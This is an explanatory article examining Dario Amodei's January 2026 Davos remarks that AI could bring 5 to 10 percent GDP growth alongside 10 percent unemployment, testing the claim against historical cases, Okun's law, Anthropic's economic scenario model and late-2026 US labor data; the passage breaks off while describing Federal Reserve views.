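# Dario Amodei's Davos 2026 remarks on fast GDP growth with high unemployment

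## What did Amodei say at Davos?

On 20 January 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI could bring economic growth of 5 or 10 percent a year together with unemployment of 10 percent. Emma Tucker, the editor-in-chief of The Wall Street Journal, was interviewing him before an audience at Journal House, the newspaper's venue in Davos, Switzerland, during the annual meeting of the World Economic Forum. Economists usually expect fast growth to create jobs, so the combination sounds close to a contradiction.

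Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that Amodei co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, after leaving OpenAI, where he was vice-president of research. He told Tucker that Anthropic's revenue rose from about $1 billion to about $10 billion in 2025. Because he sells the technology whose effects he was describing, he sees early how customers use it, and he also has a reason to want people to think it is powerful.

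### Four terms and their usual values

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces, and GDP growth is its yearly percentage rise after removing inflation. US growth has averaged a little over 2 percent since 2000. At that pace, output doubles in about 33 years, compared with 14 years at 5 percent and just over seven at 10 percent. US growth has passed 5 percent in only one year this century, 2021, when the economy was recovering from the pandemic.

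The unemployment rate is the share of the labor force without a job and looking for one, so it excludes people who have stopped looking. The US rate was a little under 4.5 percent when Amodei spoke. Since the Second World War it has reached 10 percent only three times, in 1982–83, in October 2009 and in the spring and summer of 2020, each during or in the aftermath of a deep recession. Ten percent of the US labor force of roughly 170 million is about 17 million people, more than double the number unemployed in January 2026.

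Labor productivity is output per hour worked, or per worker if hours do not change. In the United States it rises by around 2 percent in a typical year. Fast GDP growth with high unemployment depends heavily on productivity growth, because if fewer people work and output still grows, productivity has to rise faster than output. Labor share is the part of national income that goes to workers instead of owners of capital. In the United States it has long been somewhat over half on the usual measures. It can fall while GDP rises, which is one way a fast-growing economy can leave many people no better off.

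### The passage, clause by clause

Tucker opened by asking whether businesses, policymakers and governments were doing enough to prepare for AI. Amodei answered "No", then elaborated. He argued that AI's benefits and harms are both extreme, and raised the economic side as an example, calling it "one of the risks". Chiang published the interview in *Read With Me* from automatic captions. The captions garble some names, but they match the quotations in the Journal's report, which Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Government Should Help Ensure AI's Economic Upside Is Shared* (2026) excerpts at length.

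Amodei said "the signature of this technology" is that it will lead to a world of "very high GDP growth" and "potentially also" high unemployment and inequality. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Could Increase Both Economic Growth* omits "potentially" and presents both trends as the signature. For the rest of the interview, he continued to distinguish between the growth he predicted and the high unemployment he thought possible. He said fast growth in rich countries was something "I predict we're going to get" and that "the pie is going to grow much larger". He was nearly as sure that AI would displace many workers. Displaced workers can find other jobs, though, and he described a high unemployment rate only as a possibility.

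Amodei said "we could have" GDP growth of 5 or 10 percent along with 10 percent unemployment, and that this combination is "not logically inconsistent at all".

GDP growth measures how fast output changes, and the unemployment rate measures the share of the labor force that wants work and lacks it. These definitions allow any combination of the two. A skeptical economist would accept this but ask whether a real economy would combine fast growth with high unemployment. At Journal House, Amodei offered one reason to think it would: "We've never had a technology that's this disruptive."

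Amodei gave no date or probability for these numbers. He also didn't name a country or say whether 10 percent unemployment would be a year-long spike or a lasting condition. For growth, he gave two round numbers, "five or 10", which the Journal reported as a range of 5 to 10 percent. His numbers therefore illustrate what could happen and can't be scored as a forecast. A year of ordinary growth and ordinary unemployment would not prove him wrong.

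Amodei was less careful about history, moving from a qualified claim to an absolute one. He first said that high growth and high unemployment together are "not a combination we've almost ever seen before". After describing the normal pattern, in which high growth means "lots of jobs for everyone", and adding that "it's always been like that in the past", he said "it's just never happened that way before". A single case in the historical record would disprove the absolute claim but not the qualified one.

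### What he attached to the pairing

Amodei described programming as a microcosm of the wider economy. He said some engineering leads at Anthropic had told him they no longer write code and instead edit what Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's latest model, writes. Anthropic had built Claude Cowork, a version of its coding tool for other office tasks, in about a week and a half, almost entirely with that model. He predicted that software would become cheap, "maybe essentially free". He said engineers who still do 10 percent of the work have a job or can move up a level, but "that's not going to last forever", and careers that took decades to build may vanish.

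The example shows how output can rise while the need for labor falls. But it describes one occupation at one company, as told by the head of that company, and the engineers were still employed. Such a change could lead to 10 percent unemployment only if the same thing happened in other occupations and the people affected did not find other work.

Tucker asked how a society might organize itself for such a world, and Amodei gave three steps, the first of which is measurement. Anthropic publishes an Economic Index, then about a year old, which uses Claude to analyze conversations with Claude. It tracks the tasks and industries involved, how use is spread across US states and countries, and whether users automate a task or get help with it. Amodei said policy will be "blind and misinformed" until someone measures the shape of the transition. He said the index is a first step, not a solution.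 It records what people do with one company's model, so it cannot by itself show whether anyone has lost a job.

Amodei's second step was to help people adapt, either by using AI in their current jobs or by changing jobs. He expected more work in the physical world and less in what he called the knowledge work economy, with robotics advancing more slowly.

In his third step, Amodei gave government a role in sharing out the gains. Unemployment would create a need for redistribution, which growth would help fund. Without that growth, the case for government help would remain, but it would be harder to pay for. He said the budget might even balance without anyone trying, "because there's so much growth". He concluded that it was time to worry less about discouraging growth and more about "making sure that everyone gets a part of that growth", and acknowledged that this was "the opposite of the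 prevailing sentiment now".

Near the end, a woman in the audience asked what AI companies owe to countries and people who fall behind. Amodei described what he called the nightmare, an "emerging zeroth world country" of about 10 million people, 7 million in Silicon Valley and 3 million scattered elsewhere, whose economy becomes disconnected from everyone else's. If growth were 10 percent overall, it might be 50 percent there. Axios' *Trump, AI at Davos* (2026) put this remark first in its list of revelations from the meeting, rather than his pairing of fast GDP growth with high unemployment.

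The two ideas are arithmetically consistent, though Amodei did not present the calculation. Suppose such an enclave produces a fifth of a country's output and grows by 50 percent in a year while output everywhere else stays flat. National output then grows by 10 percent. If the enclave produces a tenth, national growth is 5 percent. A country could therefore reach either of his growth figures while the economy stagnated for nearly everyone.

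### The panel and the Bloomberg interview

Amodei told Tucker that he had just been on a panel with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, chaired the panel, which was called "The Day After AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across the whole range of mental tasks). She pointed out that economists had so far found no discernible effect of AI on the labor market and asked whether Amodei still expected half of entry-level white-collar jobs to disappear within one to five years.

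Amodei said, "I have about the same view," according to the World Economic Forum's speech-recognition transcript. He thought the first small effects might be showing in software, and he could foresee Anthropic needing fewer junior people and then fewer intermediate-level people.

In this exchange he gave a better reason for expecting high unemployment than he gave Tucker, though he gave no growth or unemployment figures. He first acknowledged that labor markets adapt: 80 percent of people once farmed, and as machines took over farming, people moved into factories and later into knowledge work. He also said that employers' use of AI lags behind what it can do, which is how he reconciled his prediction that AI will be better than humans at everything in perhaps one or two years with his prediction that entry-level jobs will be lost over as many as five. But he worried that AI's abilities keep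 compounding and that at some point, "somewhere between a year and five years", the change "will overwhelm our ability to adapt".

The argument assumes that AI takes over tasks faster than people can retrain, move and find employers who want them. It does not assume that work runs out, and it allows for unemployment to fall again once people catch up. Amodei traced his disagreement with Hassabis over timing to the single question of how soon AI that writes code begins to speed up the development of better AI.

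The third appearance that day was an interview with John Micklethwait, Bloomberg's editor-in-chief. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) led with his attack on chip exports. Stellar Moments' *Dario Amodei on the Exponential That's About to Zoom Past Us* (2026), a set of unsigned notes, covers the economic part, but it is weaker evidence of his wording than the Journal's quotations. According to the notes, he forecast very fast growth with "high unemployment or underemployment" and high inequality. Underemployed people have some work but fewer hours than they want, or work well below their skills. The unemployment rate counts them as employed, so a country could fit the Bloomberg version of his forecast with an unemployment rate of 5 percent.

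The hedge about history was also missing. The notes quote him as saying, "I don't think that's a macroeconomic combination we've ever seen before." He added that people might associate fast growth with inflation, but not with high unemployment. He said AI differs because it "moves up the cognitive waterline" and so displaces a whole class of workers across many industries at once. Laid-off workers usually move to an industry that the new technology has not reached, and he was suggesting that there may be fewer of those. He also estimated that AI could already do about ten times what large companies were able to use it for, since their staff need years to learn it. That delay would slow both the displacement and the growth.

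### The May 2025 version

Amodei had already paired fast growth with high unemployment almost eight months earlier, in May 2025, when he described to Axios a future in which cancer is cured, the budget balances, "the economy grows at 10% a year" and "20% of people don't have jobs". Axios called this "one very possible scenario" in his mind. He presumably meant an unemployment rate of 20 percent, since about two in five American adults have no job in normal times, most of them because they are retired, studying or caring for family.

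The same article carried the forecast that made him known on the subject. In Axios's paraphrase, AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. The article said employers might stop creating positions, then stop filling vacant ones, and then replace existing staff with AI agents, which are programs that carry out whole tasks by themselves. The forecasts of job losses and of unemployment are separate claims, because how far unemployment rises when entry-level jobs disappear depends on how many people find other work and how many stop looking, and so are no longer counted as unemployed.

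| Occasion | Growth | Joblessness | Time frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, May 2025 | 10% a year | "20% of people don't have jobs"; separately, unemployment of 10–20% | One to five years, for the unemployment forecast |
| Davos panel (World Economic Forum) | No figure | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs | One to five years |
| Journal House (Chiang) | 5 or 10% | 10%, "potentially" | None |
| Davos, Bloomberg (Stellar Moments) | "Very fast" | Unemployment or underemployment, no rate given | None for the pairing; about four and a half years for entry-level jobs |

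The unemployment rate Amodei gave at Davos was half the one he gave in May and matched the bottom of the range Axios reported then. He repeated his original growth figure of 10 percent but also gave a lower one, and he added the claims about logic and history. His remedies at Journal House were vaguer than in May, when he had floated a "token tax" that would take perhaps 3 percent of AI companies' revenue from each use of a model and redistribute it.

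At Davos, at least, Amodei's forecast had hardly changed. He reaffirmed the one-to-five-year window on the panel, and the four and a half years in the Bloomberg notes end in mid-2030, roughly five years after May 2025. The smaller number he gave Tucker, 10 percent, was most likely a rounder and safer example of the same worry. That June, he repeated both the entry-level forecast and the pairing of fast growth with high unemployment in a Bloomberg film, *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), though Fortune (2026) wrote in July that his framing had "shifted considerably over the past year".

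## Has fast growth ever come with high unemployment?

Fast growth has come with high unemployment several times. The US economy grew by almost 9 percent or more in each year from 1934 to 1936, while at least a tenth of the labor force was out of work. Several European countries had similar years in the 1990s and 2000s. Amodei's claim that this has never happened is therefore false, though he was right that it is rare. But most of these economies were recovering from a slump and their unemployment was already falling, unlike in the situation he was describing.

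### Okun's law

Economists expect fast growth to reduce unemployment partly because of a pattern the American economist Arthur Okun described in 1962. Unemployment tends to fall when output grows faster than its trend and to rise when output grows more slowly. Trend growth is the rate that keeps unemployment steady, and it is normally above zero because productivity and the labor force both tend to grow. If each worker produces 1.5 percent more than last year and the labor force is 0.5 percent larger, output has to grow by about 2 percent to keep the unemployment rate the same.

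A common rule of thumb for the United States is that each point of growth above trend lowers the unemployment rate by half a point over a year:

change in unemployment rate = −0.5 × (GDP growth − trend growth)

If trend growth is 2 percent, growth of 5 percent is three points above trend, so unemployment falls by 1.5 points. An economy that started with 10 percent unemployment would reach 8.5 percent after one year and 4 percent after four. If it grew by 10 percent a year, unemployment would fall by four points a year. Unemployment falls by less than the extra growth because employers first give existing staff more hours, and because a better job market attracts people who had not been looking for work.

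As long as trend growth stays near 2 percent, fast growth can coincide with 10 percent unemployment for a year or two after a deep slump, but the growth soon brings unemployment down.

### The historical cases

These are some of the years when growth was about 5 percent or more and unemployment was about 10 percent or more, followed by two years in the United States that came close.

| Country and year | GDP growth (%) | Unemployment rate (%) | Rate a year earlier (%) |
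|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1934 | 10.8 | 21.7 (Darby: 17.0) | 24.9 (24.0) |
| United States, 1935 | 8.9 | 20.1 (Darby: 15.2) | 21.7 (17.0) |
| United States, 1936 | 12.9 | 16.9 (Darby: 10.1) | 20.1 (15.2) |
| Ireland, 1995 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Lithuania, 2001 | 6.5 | 17 | 16 |
| Lithuania, 2003 | 10.5 | 12 | 14 |
| Poland, 2004 | 5 | 19 | 20 |
| Slovakia, 2004 | 5 | 18 | 18 |
| Slovakia, 2007 | 11 | 11 | 13 |
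| *Near case:* United States, 1983 | 4.6 | 9.6 | 9.7 |
| *Near case:* United States, 1984 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 9.6 |

The American growth figures are from DBnomics' *Gross domestic product (line 1)*, a copy of the official Bureau of Economic Analysis series. The European figures approximate the World Bank and Eurostat measures, which revisions have shifted by a few tenths of a point. Ireland's GDP includes the profits of foreign companies based there, so it overstates how fast Irish incomes grew.

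The American unemployment figures for the 1930s are less certain than their decimal places make them look. The Congressional Research Service's *The Labor Market During the Great Depression and the Current Recession* explains that the federal government had no monthly labor force survey until March 1940. Statisticians later reconstructed the earlier rates and counted people on government work programs, such as the Works Progress Administration, as unemployed.

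Darby (1975), in *Three-and-a-Half Million U.S. Employees Have Been Mislaid*, argued that this was a mistake. Most of these people worked 24 to 40 hours a week at competitive wages, though over a year they earned about half as much as the average full-time employee. The modern definition would count them as employed. Counting the roughly 3.65 million of them in 1936 as employed cuts that year's unemployment rate from 16.9 to 10.1 percent. A separate monthly series, FRED's *Unemployment Rate for United States*, averages about 19 percent for 1934, between the two estimates for that year.

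Darby's figures are closer to what people now mean by the unemployment rate. The older figures better show how many people could not find an ordinary job, since the government created the relief jobs to make up for a shortage of other work. Unemployment was above 10 percent in all three years on either count, so the choice does not affect the answer to Amodei's claim. In 1936, growth was 12.9 percent and unemployment was 10.1 percent on Darby's count, which is close to the higher version of Amodei's pairing.

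Still, such years are rare in the American record. On the older count, growth was at least 5 percent and unemployment at least 10 percent in only six of the 95 years from 1930 to 2024: 1934 to 1937, 1939 and 1940. The year 1941 narrowly missed, with growth of 17.7 percent and unemployment of 9.9 percent. Since the Second World War, the closest full calendar year was 1983, which fell just short of both thresholds. In the spring of that year, unemployment was just above 10 percent and output was growing at an annual rate of more than 5 percent.

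### Recovery, persistence and technology

High unemployment can accompany fast growth in different ways. After a slump, it may still be high but falling as the economy recovers. It may also stay high for years while the economy grows fast. Or it may rise because the technology driving the growth is replacing workers.

In 1934–36 the United States was recovering from a slump in which output had fallen by about a quarter and unemployment had risen from 3.2 percent in 1929 to about 25 percent in 1933. Okun's rule fits the recovery surprisingly well. Growth from 1934 to 1936 adds up to 32.6 points, or 26.6 points above a 2 percent trend, so the rule predicts a 13.3-point fall in unemployment. Unemployment fell by 13.9 points on Darby's count, but by only 8 on the older count, which treated people in relief jobs as unemployed. Unemployment also fell in Ireland in 1995, Lithuania in 2003 and Slovakia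 in 2007.

Technology cost some Americans their jobs in the 1930s. According to the Congressional Research Service, tractors and mechanical cotton pickers displaced sharecropping families, and assembly lines let factories replace skilled workers, often older men, with semiskilled ones. By 1937 output was about 5 percent above its 1929 level, yet unemployment was still 9.2 percent on Darby's count and 14.3 percent on the older one. The labor force had grown by nearly 5 million since 1929, while the number of nonfarm jobs had only just recovered. But unemployment first rose as output collapsed, and clerical and professional jobs grew over the decade.

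Lithuania in 2001 and Poland in 2004 are better candidates for persistent unemployment. Lithuania's economy grew by about 6.5 percent, but its unemployment rate rose by about a point because companies were still cutting staff after the 1999 recession, which followed Russia's financial crisis. Unemployment then fell by more than three points in 2002, so the delay was short. Poland's economy grew by 5 percent in 2004, and unemployment fell by less than a point, to about 19 percent, but by 2007 the rate was below 10 percent. In Slovakia, unemployment took a little longer to fall. It stayed at around 18 percent in 2003 and 2004, although the economy grew by just over 5 percent in both years.

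South Africa shows more clearly than any of these examples that mass unemployment can persist through at least three years of fast growth. Its economy grew by more than 5 percent a year from 2005 to 2007, while its official unemployment rate stayed above 20 percent. Economists usually attribute the unemployment to the legacy of apartheid, including poor schooling and housing far from jobs, rather than to a new technology.

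The unemployment in Lithuania and Slovakia partly resembled technological unemployment. Companies there adopted foreign machinery and methods and cut workers they had kept on since the communist period, so output per worker rose quickly. But both countries were catching up with richer ones, using existing technology that had not caused mass unemployment where it came from. Many Lithuanians, Poles and Slovaks also found work abroad after their countries joined the European Union in 2004. If AI reduced the demand for workers in most rich countries at once, moving abroad would help much less.

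Amodei predicts more than fast growth alongside high unemployment. He expects AI to cause both, by driving growth and displacing people faster than they can find other work. None of these cases is a clear example of such technological unemployment, and it would be new for it to reach 10 percent of the labor force in an economy growing by at least 5 percent.

A skeptic can fairly count the lack of a precedent for fast growth with high unemployment as evidence against Amodei. Americans worried a great deal about automation in the early 1960s, but the economy then grew by an average of nearly 6 percent a year from 1962 to 1966, and unemployment fell from 6.7 percent in 1961 to 3.8 percent in 1966. This is the best historical evidence against the pairing, because employers still wanted more workers while machines were improving. It is not decisive, because those machines could do only a small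 part of what people did, and Amodei's forecast is about AI that can do most office work. But he still needs an argument from outside the historical record for why this time would be different.

### When trend growth itself rises

Okun's law does not rule out Amodei's scenario either. It describes how unemployment changes when growth departs from its trend, but does not predict the trend itself. The usual expectation that 5 percent growth brings plenty of jobs depends on a trend of about 2 percent.

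If AI raised productivity fast enough to bring trend growth to 10 percent a year, output would have to grow by 10 percent a year just to keep unemployment steady. Actual growth of 5 percent, a boom by today's standards, would fall five points short, and by the same half-point rule unemployment would rise by 2.5 points a year. Starting from 4 percent, it would reach 11.5 percent after three years. If growth then rose to 10 percent, unemployment would stay at 11.5 percent. Okun's law is therefore compatible with 10 percent unemployment at either of Amodei's growth figures.

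Lithuania in 2001 is a rough example on a smaller scale. If unemployment rises by a point while output grows by 6.5 percent, the half-point rule implies trend growth of about 8.5 percent that year. One year is too short to establish a trend, and the lag after the recession probably accounts for some of the rise in unemployment. The half-point figure is an average from ordinary American booms and slumps, and might be quite different in an economy that AI was transforming.

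So under the law, the disagreement is instead about whether AI can raise trend growth that far and whether spending would then, for several years in a row, fall short of what the economy could produce.

### The United States in late 2026

Ten months after Amodei spoke, American growth had picked up and unemployment had fallen. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reported that the government had raised its estimate of third-quarter growth from an annual rate of 3.4 percent to 4.3 percent. Output rose by about 1.1 percent in those three months, which would amount to 4.3 percent if the pace lasted a year. The annual rate was 2.2 percent in the second quarter and 0.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025, so growth over a full year was well below 5 percent.

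AI contributed to the third-quarter figure mainly through spending on it. Brown attributed the upward revision to consumer spending and to business investment, which the AI buildout and software had lifted. Building a data center adds to GDP even if the AI inside it never does anyone's job. If AI were already replacing labor on a large scale, productivity should be rising unusually fast, but its increase over the year was close to normal, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In the third quarter, productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), but quarterly rates vary a lot. Both figures predate the GDP revision, so the bureau may raise them.

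*US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports a November unemployment rate of 4.0 percent, or about 7 million people. Reaching Amodei's figure of 10 percent would take roughly 10 million more. The rate had fallen since January, moving further from that figure.

The low rate makes the job market look healthier than it was. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment fell only because people left the labor force, which had shrunk by a million over the year. If all of those million people had stayed in the labor force but been unemployed, the unemployment rate would have been about 4.6 percent. Retirement and lower immigration can also shrink the labor force, though, so AI may not have pushed anyone out.

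Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics read the same numbers as a sign of strength, arguing that employers couldn't hire because nearly everyone who wanted a job had one. This explanation doesn't fit well with wages, which rose by 3 percent over the year while prices rose by 3.7 percent. Employers who are short of workers usually have to offer larger raises.

The best hint of what Amodei described comes from white-collar jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) covers a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two job-market research groups. The study estimated that there were about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had followed its 2005–19 trend. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that employers were hiring fewer people rather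 than laying more off. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–26 average, while across the wider economy it had barely changed.

This fits Amodei's account of employers who stop creating junior positions before they dismiss anyone. But the researchers pointed to higher interest rates and to companies unwinding their huge pandemic-era hiring, which could also explain it. Those explanations are more likely for at least the early part of the decline, because ChatGPT was less than six months old in April 2023 and few companies could have reorganized their work around AI by then. The size of the gap also depends on assuming that white-collar jobs would otherwise have kept growing as they did before the pandemic. Even if AI had eliminated all 1.5 million jobs, and everyone who would have held them were looking for work, the unemployment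 rate would be only about 5 percent.

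## Could AI cause fast growth and high unemployment at once?

AI could cause fast growth and high unemployment at once if it took over office work much faster than people could change occupations. In an economic model that Anthropic published in September 2026, unemployment can reach about 12 percent by 2030, in a scenario where the economy is growing by 15 percent a year. When growth is close to 5 percent, the lower of Amodei's two figures, unemployment in the model is below 5 percent.

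### The productivity it would take

Suppose unemployment rises from 4 to 10 percent while the labor force and working hours stay the same. The share of the labor force in work falls from 96 to 90 percent, which means 6.25 percent fewer workers. If that takes three years, employment shrinks by about 2.1 percent a year. Productivity then has to rise faster than output:

productivity growth = (1 + GDP growth) ÷ (1 − 0.021) − 1

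While unemployment is rising, GDP growth of 5 percent a year would require productivity to grow about 7.3 percent a year, and GDP growth of 10 percent would require about 12.4 percent. Productivity usually grows about 2 percent a year. Most of the required productivity growth is due to the GDP growth rather than the job losses. Once unemployment stopped rising, productivity growth of 5 or 10 percent would be enough.

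Rapid productivity growth alone doesn't put anyone out of work. If customers bought everything a full workforce could make, employers could keep all their staff, and the economy would grow by 7.3 percent rather than 5 percent. An explanation of Amodei's combination of fast growth and high unemployment must therefore also include why employers would want fewer people and why those people would not soon find other jobs.

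### How the Anthropic Institute's model works

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) offer such a reason in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which models the US economy up to 2030. The Anthropic Institute, led by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, published the paper, so it is not independent support for Amodei. Outside economists, including Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, commented on a draft, but Anthropic did not ask them to endorse it. Korinek and colleagues present three scenarios without assigning them probabilities, and do not regard them as predictions.

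The model divides work into tasks, such as reviewing a contract. In the model, AI affects only the tasks of cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62 percent of American workers. By the model's estimates for mid-2026, AI can handle 14 percent of all tasks in the economy and people use it for those tasks 10 percent of the time, so AI has a part in 1.4 percent of the economy's work.

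Tasks done with AI cost less, so total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labor and capital, rises. The gain is roughly the labor share times the share of work done with AI times the saving on each of those tasks. With a labor share of 60 percent, 12 percent of work done with AI and a saving of 0.45 on a logarithmic scale, the gain is 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45, or about 3 percent. GDP rises by more than that because higher returns attract investment in machines and computing.

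Employers then need fewer cognitive workers. When AI does a task by itself, the money that used to pay a worker goes to the owners of the software and computers. When AI only helps, the worker finishes sooner, which lowers the price and brings in more orders. In the model, those orders use up half of the labor saved. Meanwhile, as the economy gets richer, demand rises for builders, electricians and others whose jobs AI does not affect.

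If cognitive workers' pay fell immediately to the level at which employers would keep everyone, there would be hardly any extra unemployment. In the model, pay closes only half the gap to that level each year, so employers lay off workers they don't want to keep at the current wage.

The displaced workers look for jobs in other occupations, where their experience counts for less. Korinek and colleagues estimate from past job moves that searching outside one's own occupational group is about 17 percent as effective as searching within it. They keep that figure in the modest scenario but lower it to 8 percent in the substantial one and 4 percent in the extreme one. Managers and professionals rarely switch groups even in normal times, and switching would presumably be harder if many people tried at once. Unemployment rises by the number of people displaced from cognitive occupations minus the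 number hired into other occupations.

Amodei reasoned in the same way on the Davos panel. The model adds numbers, which show how fast the change would have to be.

### Unemployment in the three scenarios

| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP above the no-AI path | 0% | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
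| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Fall in cognitive jobs since mid-2026 | None | 0.5% | 3.9% | 21.5% |
| Cognitive workers' unemployment rate | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Overall unemployment rate | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the interactive version of the model, unemployment stays within its historical range if growth is at most about twice normal. Unemployment exceeds its highest annual rate since the Second World War, just under 10 percent, only in the extreme scenario.

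This result fits poorly with the lower version of Amodei's pairing, because growth of about 5 percent comes with unemployment less than half the rate he gave. None of the three scenarios ends with growth of 10 percent. Interpolating linearly between the substantial and extreme scenarios gives unemployment of about 8 percent at that growth rate, but this is a rough estimate because the extreme scenario also makes changing occupations harder.

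Slow retraining cannot explain 10 percent unemployment at the lower growth rate. In the substantial scenario, AI displaces only 2.5 percent of all workers from cognitive occupations, and most of them have moved to other jobs by 2030. Even if none had, unemployment would be only about 6 percent. Slower wage adjustment also makes little difference. When Korinek and colleagues assumed that half the wage gap would remain after seven years, unemployment in the substantial scenario was 5.2 percent instead of 4.6 percent.

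Wage flexibility matters far more in the extreme scenario. The same very sticky wages raise unemployment to 15.2 percent, while fully flexible wages cut it to 3.1 percent. But with flexible wages, cognitive workers earn 42 percent less than they would have without AI, so most office workers would be much worse off even though unemployment would be far below Amodei's 10 percent.

In the three scenarios, AI becomes more disruptive only as it becomes more powerful. But AI might also replace many people while making their work only slightly cheaper, which would fit his lower figure better. Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo call this "so-so" automation. Korinek and colleagues tried a version in which AI is as capable as in the substantial scenario but automates as much of the work it affects as in the extreme one, no new tasks are created, and the supply of capital is limited. GDP ends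 up 7.2 percent above the no-AI path, and total labor income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of no-AI GDP. They give no unemployment rate. It would probably be higher than 4.6 percent, though weaker productivity gains also make 5 percent growth harder to reach.

When put into the model, the American public's expectations about AI produce roughly the substantial scenario. In August 2026 the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults for Anthropic. It asked when AI would be able to do various tasks, how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation. The median answer for the job search was about eight months, compared with three in normal times. Korinek and colleagues ran the model on the answers of the 3,259 people who answered all five questions. The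 median result was growth of 5.3 percent and unemployment of 4.6 percent. The model calculated both figures from the survey answers, and respondents were not asked to forecast either one.

### What the model leaves out

Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* that the model calculates how much the economy can produce, but not whether anyone will buy it. People who lose their jobs spend less, so other companies sell less and may lay off staff too. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot produce this spiral.

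One reply is that the income still goes to someone. In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn about as much as they would have without AI, and the owners of capital earn 81 percent more. Demand would hold up if those owners spent or invested the money, but wealthy people tend to save more of each extra dollar. The government could also redistribute some of the income. Korinek and colleagues calculate that transferring about 9 percent of GDP to cognitive workers would keep their income at its no-AI level and still leave everyone else more than 20 percent better off. The transfer would be about as large as US spending on Social Security and Medicare combined.

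If demand fell short, unemployment would be higher and growth lower than in the table. The substantial scenario would then move closer to 10 percent unemployment but further from 5 percent growth, so weak demand would not produce both at once. The model also omits spending on data centers, which raises demand while they are being built.

Other critics think AI would create more work than the model allows. Some of Anthropic's reviewers doubted that the exposed occupations would shrink. If AI halved the cost of legal advice and people bought three times as much of it, law firms would need more lawyers. This can't happen in the model because it assumes that demand responds weakly to price, although published estimates of that response vary widely. In May, Fortune (2026) reported a similar argument from Amodei, who spoke of the last 10 percent of a job expanding once AI does the rest. The argument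 fails for work that AI does entirely alone, because greater demand for that work wouldn't require more people to do it.

New kinds of tasks could also help. The modest scenario adds one new task for people for every two that AI automates, the substantial scenario adds one for every four, and the extreme scenario adds none. Korinek and colleagues cite estimates that new tasks roughly kept pace with automation in the United States from 1947 to 1987 and appeared at about half the rate of automation from 1987 to 2017. The extreme scenario therefore assumes a break with 70 years of history. That assumption is reasonable only if AI can also do most new cognitive tasks as they appear, which earlier machines could not do.

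Korinek and colleagues exclude rapid advances in robotics from their model. Displaced office workers in the model can eventually move into physical jobs, where pay in the extreme scenario rises to a third above its no-AI level. If robots took many of those jobs too, unemployment could go well above 12 percent.

More than one reviewer argued that the model understates how much AI could speed up research. Even in the extreme scenario, AI adds only 0.6 percent to the stock of useful ideas by 2030, because research budgets grow no faster than GDP and new ideas get harder to find. Korinek and colleagues agree that this figure is probably too low. More discoveries would make 10 percent growth easier to reach, but they would raise unemployment only if they also helped AI replace people faster.

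Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. It requires the share of work done with AI to rise about twentyfold, from 1.4 to 30 percent, in three and a half years. Anthropic says this would likely take self-improving AI and rapid adoption. Korinek and colleagues reply that nobody can yet rule out any of the three scenarios. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, Korinek said the next year or two would show how quickly AI is improving and spreading.

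The economists Ben Moll, who had commented on the draft, and Alex Imas have dismissed predictions of double-digit growth within a decade. As Nolan reports, they noted that becoming ten times richer in 15 years would take growth of 16.6 percent a year. That is the growth rate of the extreme scenario, whose 15.4 percent is a logarithmic figure equal to about 16.6 percent in ordinary terms. Moll listed five things that would all have to go right:

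- AI would have to spread faster than any earlier automation.
- People would have to keep spending on whatever it made cheap.
- There would have to be enough demand for all the new output.
- No major cyber incident could derail trust and investment.
- AI would have to start improving itself through automated research.

Moll suspects that AI insiders generalize from their own industry to the whole economy. He and Imas were writing about explosive growth in general, not Amodei's combination of fast growth and high unemployment. But if they are right, the only Anthropic scenario with unemployment above 10 percent cannot happen this decade.

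### What central bankers and economists expect

Two governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, described similar combinations within five weeks of Amodei's interview, though neither mentioned him. Barr (2026), in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, called one of three scenarios a "jobless boom". In it, AI agents replace many professional and service workers, layoffs soar, and unemployment is widespread at first. Later, people leave the labor force because employers have no use for them. He gave no figures. He thought the evidence so far fitted gradual adoption better, and he expected a painful but fairly short disruption followed by new jobs.

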